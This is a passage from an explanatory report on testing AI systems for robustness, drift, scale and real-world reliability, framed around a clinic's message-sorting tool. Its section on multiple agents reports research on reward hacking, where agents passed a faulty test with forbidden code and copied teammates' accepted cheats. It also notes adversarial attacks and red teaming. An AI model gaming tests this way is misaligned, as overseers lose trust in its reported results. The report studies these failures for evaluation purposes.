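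A change of hardware is easy to overlook because the inputs may look the same. When a developer moves a network to different hardware, the calculations may use fewer decimal places or run in a different order, so a message that scored just above the sorter's cut-off could end up just below it. ISO/IEC therefore recommend checking that the system still meets its thresholds after such a move.

Drift is change over time, and AESIA distinguishes two forms that need different responses. In *data drift*, the mix of inputs changes, as when a flu wave brings more messages about fever. The clinics can still use their old labels, but they need more messages of the newly common kind. In the other form, the right answer for the same input changes. If regulators warn that a common drug can cause a dangerous rash, "I've had a mild rash since starting the tablets" becomes urgent. Some of the old labels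 are then wrong, and testing on them would count missed emergencies as correct.

Before deployment, the clinics can check for past drift by comparing recall on messages from different months. To detect future drift, they need to keep testing. ISO/IEC's draft requires organisations to collect representative data regularly during operation and apply the thresholds from the original validation. How often they do this depends on the risk.

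### Deliberate changes

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make a model fail. Random noise is a poor substitute in a test, so the tester needs a worst-case measure of recall:

*R*(*ε*) = (1/*n*) ∑ min { *c*(*x*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *ε* }.

The sum covers the *n* urgent messages *x*. The distance *d* could be the number of letters changed, *ε* is the largest change allowed, and *c*(*x*′) is 1 if the sorter flags the changed message *x*′ and 0 if it does not. A message counts as caught only if the sorter flags every version within distance *ε*. ISO/IEC's draft uses an error rate under a fixed maximum perturbation to express the same idea.

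Testers can't check every version of a message, because a message of 300 letters has about 28 million versions with exactly two letters changed. They search for a failing version instead, so their result is an upper limit on *R*(*ε*). Suppose the sorter flags 180 of the 200 original messages, and testers find a failing version for 30 of those. The worst-case recall is then at most 75%, and a better search might lower that limit to 65%. A formal proof gives a lower limit. If the vendor could prove that 90 messages have no failing version, the worst-case recall would be at least 45%.

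The attacks that matter depend on who would gain from them. Few people would want the sorter to miss their own emergency, but some might imitate one to get a faster reply. If 2% of the people sending ordinary messages did so, the sorter would raise about 186 false alarms a day on top of the present 490. The clinics should therefore test deliberate changes mainly on ordinary messages and count how many more are flagged.

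NIST is revising its vocabulary for this field. On 9 November it published a draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026), which is open for comment until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning method, the stage of the life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. It builds on an earlier series that includes an edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). According to NIST's announcement (2026), the new edition focuses on attacks on AI agents, which have their own index.

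A robustness score such as "95% of attacks resisted" means little unless the tester also states what the attackers knew about the system, what they could change and what they were trying to achieve.

### How far rewording changes language models' scores

A harmless change to a large language model's *prompt*, the text someone gives the model, can change its answer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the earlier evidence, including a gap of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between prompt formats with the same meaning. That gap is an extreme case, and results from experiments in 2025 and 2026 are more mixed.

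*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy on original benchmark questions with their accuracy on 1,000 samples of generated paraphrases. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, but the results suggested that benchmarks may overestimate what models can do.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, covered more kinds of change. They tested two commercial models and six open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download) on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of change, they took the version that did the most damage on each benchmark and averaged the losses. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

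| Model | Typing errors and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Word-level noise hurt every model, while paraphrases did little harm to most of them. Combined changes were usually worse, with losses of up to about 45% for one small model. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step made it more accurate, but only reduced its average loss under three word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

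*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger numbers. A language model rewrote 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, for example by adding a persona or reordering the text. A second model discarded versions that no longer had the same answer, which left about 20 per problem. Eight open-weight models then answered the originals and the remaining versions, with the randomness in their answers switched off. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording. Its score was 38.2% when a problem counted as correct only if Phi-4 got the original and every rewording right, and 99.2% when one correct version was enough.

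A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, so Phi-4's 38.2% does not mean that it fails most users. The strict score is useful if one failure in many attempts matters, but it falls as the tester adds rewordings, so scores from tests with different numbers of rewordings are not comparable. Strong models also lost far more correct answers than they gained, partly because a model that starts at 93% can gain at most seven points.

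No person checked whether the rewordings kept the same answer or whether the automatic judge graded fairly. Thakur and colleagues call this the most important open question about their exact numbers. When other models did the rewording and judging, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 46% to as low as 34%, which is still a lot. The ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed.

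Other experiments found that rewording had almost no effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour in the rain, and detected no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices. That study measured preferences rather than correctness. *KairosAgent* (2026) reworded the part of a forecasting system's prompt that explains when to use tools, and accuracy changed by at most 1.95 points in either direction.

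These results are compatible because the researchers changed different texts and measured different things. If the clinics use a general-purpose language model, they can choose one instruction, test it and keep it unchanged. They cannot control patients' wording, so most of the testing should focus on that. Small input changes can affect classification too. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 11 classification tasks in which even extra spaces or polite phrases changed some of the models' predictions.

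*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes reporting three figures: accuracy when the system must answer every paraphrase correctly, expected accuracy across paraphrases, and accuracy when one correct answer is enough. For the clinics, the second figure predicts the number of missed emergencies, and the first identifies messages on which the sorter is unstable. The third has little value here because a patient with chest pain will usually write only once.

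### The supposed trade-off with accuracy

In the late 2010s, many researchers came to think that making a model more robust to attacks necessarily made it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) made the best-known case, using a constructed problem with one fairly reliable clue and many weak ones. A model that combines the weak clues is almost always right, but an attacker can reverse all of them with small changes. A model that ignores the weak clues is harder to fool but less accurate.

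The argument is valid for that problem, but later work cast doubt on how far it applies to real data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that, in several common image collections, pictures of different classes differed by more than attackers were allowed to change them. A model could therefore in principle be both accurate and robust, and they attributed the trade-off to training methods. ISO/IEC's draft likewise links robustness to how well the data separate.

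The trade-off between accuracy and robustness still appears in practice. Tamponi and colleagues cite work in which batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, raised accuracy but made some models more vulnerable to attack. They also report that some architectures balance the two better than others. For ordinary rewording, comparisons between models show little sign of a trade-off. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, the two most accurate models on each benchmark also had the two highest strict scores. A vendor who attributes poor robustness to high accuracy should have to support that claim with measurements of both.

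### When a robustness score misleads

A system can get a good robustness score because the tester's changes were weak. Tamponi and colleagues cite evidence that, under weaker attacks, a model trained on low-quality data can look more robust than it is. Natural changes can also be too gentle. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases may have done little harm in their tests because a language model wrote them, which could have made the questions more standard and so easier. If the clinics asked a language model to reword their messages, they might get 200 paragraphs that are tidier than what a patient in pain would write.

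Testing too few rewordings can also make a model seem more robust than it is. Thakur and colleagues found that 67% of problems had at least one rewording that changed whether the answer was correct. Testing one random rewording revealed only 30% of these unstable problems, while five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. Rewording also turned nearly one in five of the models' most confident correct answers into incorrect ones, so confidence was not a reliable substitute for testing more rewordings.

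The score can also be misleading if the developer knew the changes in advance. Suppose the clinics publish a list of 50 misspellings and the vendor adds all 50 to the training data. The sorter might then lose one point on the listed misspellings and nine on others. This resembles benchmark contamination, except that the vendor has done nothing dishonest, because training on varied spellings is a sensible way to improve a product. The clinics can tell the vendor which kinds of change they care about while keeping the particular examples secret. They should also keep one or two kinds of change entirely secret, to see whether the improvement extends to kinds the vendor did not train for.

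Attackers also adapt, so a filter that stops every known attack may fail against someone who knows how it works. A test of a defence should therefore include testers with that knowledge. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems for security. The proof extends Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to AI. For the clinics, this means adding new tricks and misspellings to the test set as they are discovered, and rerunning the old tests after each update.

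## Stability across scales

A system that works in a trial may fail when people use it more, or in larger pieces. Frameworks seldom define scale as a single quantity, and the word has at least six meanings:

| What grows | Example at the clinics | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 10,000 messages a day after a trial of 300 | Failures appear that were too rare for the trial to reveal |
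| Number of steps in a job | An agent that looks up records, replies, books and closes messages | Small error rates add up |
| Length of the input | The patient's whole medical history as well as the message | The model overlooks a detail |
| Load on the hardware | The Monday morning peak | Flags arrive late |
| Number of users or agents | Several agents share the work | Nobody takes responsibility, or bad habits spread |
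| Size of the model | The vendor switches to a larger model | Some qualities improve and others get worse |

Each kind of scale, such as the number of inputs or their length, needs its own test. A system that sorts messages could handle a million short ones and still fail on a long one.

### Number of uses

Suppose the clinics want to know how often the software files a message under the wrong patient. Staff check 300 messages by hand and find no such failure. If the software misfiles each message with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of finding none in *n* messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

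(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

This is the source of the earlier rule of thumb, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 messages, the limit is about 1%, so even with no failures in the trial, the system could misfile up to about 100 messages a day at a volume of 10,000. The true number may be far lower, but the trial can't show that. If staff had found one failure, the limit would be about 1.6%.

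To show that the software misfiles no more than one message a day on average, the clinics would need about 30,000 messages without a failure, which is three days of traffic. By the same ratio, showing that a rarer failure happens at most once a year takes about three years without one. For the worst failures, the clinics therefore need other evidence, such as an inspection of the code that matches messages to patients.

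It also matters whether errors are independent. A faulty update that misfiled every message on one day in a hundred would also produce an average error rate of 1%, but a trial on any of the other 99 days would show no errors.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

With a language model, a tester can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. For each test query, they estimated the probability *p* that the model would produce an unwanted output, even if it usually refused. They converted this into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and looked at the ten highest. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the share *S* of queries that score above *ψ* follows a straight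 line on a logarithmic scale:

ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

Fitting *a* and *b* and then extending the line to the point where *S* is 1 in 90,000 gave a forecast for the worst of 90,000 queries.

The main experiments concerned requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the probability 72% of the time.

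An error of a factor of ten is good for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it is large for a clinic. A forecast of one failure a day would be compatible with one every ten days or ten a day. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when people start asking different things, which is likely in practice.

Later work addresses other parts of the problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) split 7,725 queries into 30% for testing and 70% to represent deployment, and found that the risk measured in the test set reliably approximated the risk in the deployment set. That is a much smaller jump than a hundredfold. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where running the model many times is impractical.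 It proposes a way of grading such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that a small test gives a better forecast of its worst case. Such a model may still fail often, so a buyer would need to ask how often it fails as well as how predictably.

The clinics could use the basic idea. If the sorter caught all the urgent messages in a small test but scored many of them only just above the cut-off, the perfect result is less reassuring than it seems.

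### Number of steps

The sorter makes one decision per message. An AI agent that looks up the patient's record, checks for drug interactions, drafts a reply, books an appointment and closes the message can fail at any of these steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, that is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100.

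Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around. The number of steps *H* that a model can complete with probability *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For *s* = 50%, *H* is 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 when *p* is 99.9%. An improvement that looks tiny in a test of single steps can therefore make it feasible to do a job ten times as long.

But steps are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet by the 15th turn, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that had to answer without reasoning first, had completed fewer than half of its runs correctly, compared with the 86% that a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given.

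To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When the history contained only correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which suggests that length itself lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, so the models were more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. These were 2025 models, so the exact step counts are out of date, but the method is still a good test for an agent with a long history in its context.

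Independence can also fail in the other direction, since an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. Some runs also go wrong all at once. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes an experiment in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a destructive loop in some runs and rarely recovered. The survey treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law, which seems right. An operator can't tell from an average score of 90% whether every run is slightly flawed or one run in ten fails completely.

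Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted a constant risk of failure per minute of the time a person would need for the task. He now concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk per minute probably falls as the task proceeds. If so, agents do better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than the constant-risk model predicts.

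METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability, such as 50% or 80%. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes (600 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5). If the risk is highest at the start, the tasks would have to be even shorter. A buyer therefore can't use a ten-hour horizon as evidence that an agent is dependable for an hour.

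### Repeated runs

Agents may also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators measure this by running each task *k* times. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds, and *pass^k* is the share on which all of them do. *Pass@k* is useful if someone can pick out the successful attempt, but *pass^k* is more relevant for an agent that books appointments unattended.

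Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and ran each 20 times with 18 models. They graded the final state of the records instead of the agent's own account, because many failed attempts ended cleanly after changes to the records that looked valid. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs of each task in financial auditing. Some of the results were:

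| Test | Model | One run | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| FinancialAuditBench, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 40% | 7% |
| | GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of them. It actually did so on 47.5%, which means that its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. This helps a buyer who can find out which tasks those are. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, but a buyer could rely on it for few of them. In the financial results, GLM-5.2 is well behind GPT-6 Astra on a single run but slightly ahead on all eight, so one run is a poor basis for choosing a product.

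*Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, gives the usual way to estimate pass^*k* from eight attempts. If an agent succeeds *c* times on a task, that task contributes

C(*c*, *k*) / C(8, *k*),

the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. Six successes out of eight contribute 15/28, or 54%, to pass^2. The average over tasks predicts new runs only if attempts at a given task are independent and nothing in the setup changes. A provider that updates its model halfway through the month breaks the second condition.

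Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly). This is broader than defining reliability as working without failure for a given time. For systems that act on the world or keep memories, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds whether they can recover and whether people can govern them.

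Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. To measure robustness, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time, then divided the new accuracy by the original. Most models handled the tool failures and format changes well, but the weaker models handled rewording worse than the stronger ones. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and barely any on the general tasks.

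Their measure of outcome consistency for a task with success rate *p* is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, an earlier version of the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so the consistency figures in the preprint are out of date. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87.

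An agent that fails five times out of five also counts as perfectly consistent, so these scores are easy to misread. The least accurate agent in the tracker gets 16.7% of tasks right but has a consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others. The clinics should look at consistency only among agents that are accurate enough to consider.

### Length of the input

Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A patient's message may have 50 tokens, but a medical history can have tens of thousands. If the clinics include the history, the input can show that a patient with a mild fever is having chemotherapy, but it will also contain more details that the system could miss.

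*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most declined by a similar amount with each doubling of input length up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, some dropped sharply, which a single average over all lengths would hide. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, also across 26 models. Much of the loss came from answers about people or things that did not exist in the documents, though one model showed no decline.

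How well a model handles longer inputs also depends on the task. In *LEAPS* (2026), models remained fairly good at finding a stated fact as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but became steadily worse at keeping track of something that changed over the course of the input. A model reading a medical history needs both abilities, for example to find a penicillin allergy and to work out the patient's current dose after six adjustments.

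A system that only chooses between fixed answers, like the sorter, can also lose accuracy on longer inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Jev, a model built for such decisions, fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000–8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. The short and long inputs were different examples, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. Jev and two general language models also made least use of evidence near the middle of the text.

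The clinics can test this without new labels. They would take messages that are urgent only because of one line in the patient's history, put that line at the beginning, middle and end of histories of increasing length, and record the positions and lengths at which the system stops flagging the messages.

### Size of the model

Larger models are usually more robust to changed inputs. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness, calibration and safety generally improved with model size. In the earlier comparison of two Llama models, extra characters likewise did far more harm to the smaller one. Larger models also completed more turns of the running-total task.

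Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs. The scoring formula may also explain part of the pattern, since a small model that always fails a hard task gets the maximum score for consistency.

Size also does not guarantee stability on long inputs. In the study of questions about documents, Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models tested, dropped 26.5 points as inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and fell behind several much smaller models.

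### Load on the hardware

A model can give the right answer too late. The clinics' task statement requires a flag within one minute, including at the Monday morning peak. Suppose the servers can process 20 messages a minute. The daily average is about seven, so there seems to be plenty of room. In the simplest model of a queue, where messages arrive at random and processing times vary, the average delay in minutes is

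1 / (*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the number of messages the servers can process per minute and *λ* is the number that arrive. At seven messages a minute, the delay is about five seconds. At 18, it is 30 seconds, and at 19.5 it is two minutes. The delay grows slowly for most of the range and then very quickly, so a test at average load gives almost no warning.

*Statement 28* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to measure response times, delays and resource use under various loads, and to load-test the network and hardware. They must also test the safety measures by feeding in incorrect or harmful inputs and by deliberately making parts of the system fail. They must stress-test the reliability of the output over an extended period, with unusual cases and extreme conditions. The standard recommends, but does not require, attacks by a *red team*, people who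 try to break the system's security and privacy measures.

The standard gives no thresholds for any of this, so the agency has to choose them. For the sorter, a sensible load test would replay the busiest Monday on record at normal speed, then at one and a half times and twice that speed, and measure both the average delay in flagging messages and the delay for the slowest 1% of flags. Testers could cut the connection to the model halfway through and check that messages go back to the nurses in order of arrival. Running the test for several days would reveal faults that build up slowly, such as software that uses more memory with each message until it stops.

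The nurses are part of the load test too, because servers are easier to add than people to read the extra flags.

### Many agents at once

Organisations increasingly give work to several AI agents that divide a task, send each other messages or compete for the same resources. Three studies from late 2026 found, in different ways, that testing one agent at a time provides little information about such groups.

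*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. The researchers ran the single agent and the team about 30 times each per model.

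With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. An assessor therefore could not have predicted the team's behaviour from the single agent's, or from its behaviour on another task.

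Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole and less likely to fix harm they noticed. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though much less clearly on the news task. A language model assessed the behaviours from transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but it was given each run's outcome in advance, which could have influenced its assessments. The attempted remedies provide stronger evidence because the researchers controlled them. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

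The agents in that study shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines agents that each serve a different person. It compares a team of such agents with one coordinator acting for everyone, using 77 new scenarios in four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

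Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's appointment. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams managed both the urgent booking and the rebooking 70% of the time, compared with 85% for the coordinator. In the runs that allowed a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams did better without messaging (81%) than with it (70%). Clear instructions helped more, raising the team's success from 71% to 95% across all the clinic scenarios. They told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Different settings needed different remedies, so a fix that works for appointments may not help with a shared budget.

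*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how reward hacking, or getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading, spreads among AI agents. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents from six leading models wrote programs for problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade code written just to pass it. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

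An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the shared record still cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they did not.

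The effect varied by model and task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Most experiments began with a cheat the researcher had planted, so they show how cheating spreads more clearly than how often it starts. Still, an assessor who tested agents one by one would have missed most of the effect. If the clinics ever use a team of agents, they should test it at its planned size with a bad example in the shared record. They should also delete rejected work from that record instead of only labelling it.

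## Stability across varied uses and settings

Suppose a second group of clinics buys the sorter after reading the first group's test results. The model is the same, but the patients are older and describe pain differently. The portal cuts messages off after 500 characters, so a symptom mentioned after that point never reaches the model. A receptionist checks the flagged queue and looks for a free nurse. Many patients switch between English and Spanish in one message, and some have learned to begin every message with "urgent".

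A laboratory test holds all of this fixed, often without anyone having decided to. The consequences can be large even if recall stays the same. The share of urgent patients who get a call within the hour is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*u*,

where *r* is recall, *a* is the share of flagged urgent messages that staff answer in time, and *u* is the share of missed ones that they happen to answer in time anyway. With a recall of 90%, *a* at 95% and *u* at 30%, the first clinics reach 88.5% of urgent patients in time. If the slower handover at the second clinics reduces *a* to 70% and *u* to 10%, they reach 64%. Context specification can reveal such differences through interviews, but measuring them requires tests in the new setting or something close to it.

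### Epic's sepsis model

In an *outside validation*, people other than the developer test a system on data that the developer did not use. A well-known case in medical AI involves a model from Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software. The model estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, based on three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* later pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according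 to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One hospital could therefore have confirmed Epic's figure even though the same model ranked patients worse than chance at another.

Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a model can score well this way without telling them anything new.

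Epic released a second version in November 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, it uses a clinical definition of sepsis and each hospital trains it on local data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when each one switched it on:

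| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

This time the developer's range, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right or too low. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. But a hospital could still miss cases by relying on another's results. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37.

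The last column matters too. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and hadn't had one. Michigan's 60% therefore applies to only about 70% of its sepsis cases, which comes to 42% of the total. At Emory, the same calculation gives 54%. How quickly a hospital's laboratory processes blood affects how many patients the model can help, even though it has nothing to do with the model's quality.

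Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital. The two sites with only specialist referral hospitals, Michigan and Oregon, had sicker patients and lower AUCs. Alerts were a burden at every site, as staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

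The study compares the developer's figures with results in use, but has no results from the same four sites before launch. Results after launch are also biased, because the definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient then counts as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly. The bias is probably small here, because the old model had already been triggering alerts and the researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch. It could be much larger at a hospital that had never had alerts.

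The clinics can avoid this bias with a *silent run*, in which the sorter scores live messages for two weeks but nobody sees the flags, so the nurses' decisions can't depend on them. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The clinics have no such system yet, so a silent run would be much easier before launch than afterwards.

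Outside validation doesn't by itself take a weak product out of use. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Google's retinal screening in Thailand

Google's case better illustrates how equipment and workflow can interfere with an accurate model. Its system checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and had matched specialists in tests on stored images. Beede and colleagues (2020), a team from Google, then observed its use in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses there took the photographs and had previously waited up to ten weeks for a specialist's opinion.

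In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 21% of them because the quality was too low. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and nurses with a long queue had little time to retake photographs. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed the uploads. It is sensible for a model to reject poor images, but a test that contains only good images does not show how often this will happen.

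The team changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected images before asking any patient to travel. In a later study, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites and found that the system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the images. The early trouble showed that the clinics needed a plan for bad photographs, not that the model was unsuitable for Thailand.

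### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tries to find such problems earlier by having people use a system under controlled conditions. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) argue that accuracy and risk need separate measurements because a system can do its job well and still cause harm.

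ARIA tests each application at three levels. In *model testing*, a script sends fixed prompts to check that the application does what its maker claims. In *red teaming*, people try to make it break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it for an ordinary purpose and fill in a questionnaire afterward.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three scenarios were discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. In the meal scenario, the script included requests for hamburger and hot dog recipes that suited someone with a nut allergy or coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get forbidden ingredients into a recipe, and field testers planned meals around their own diets.

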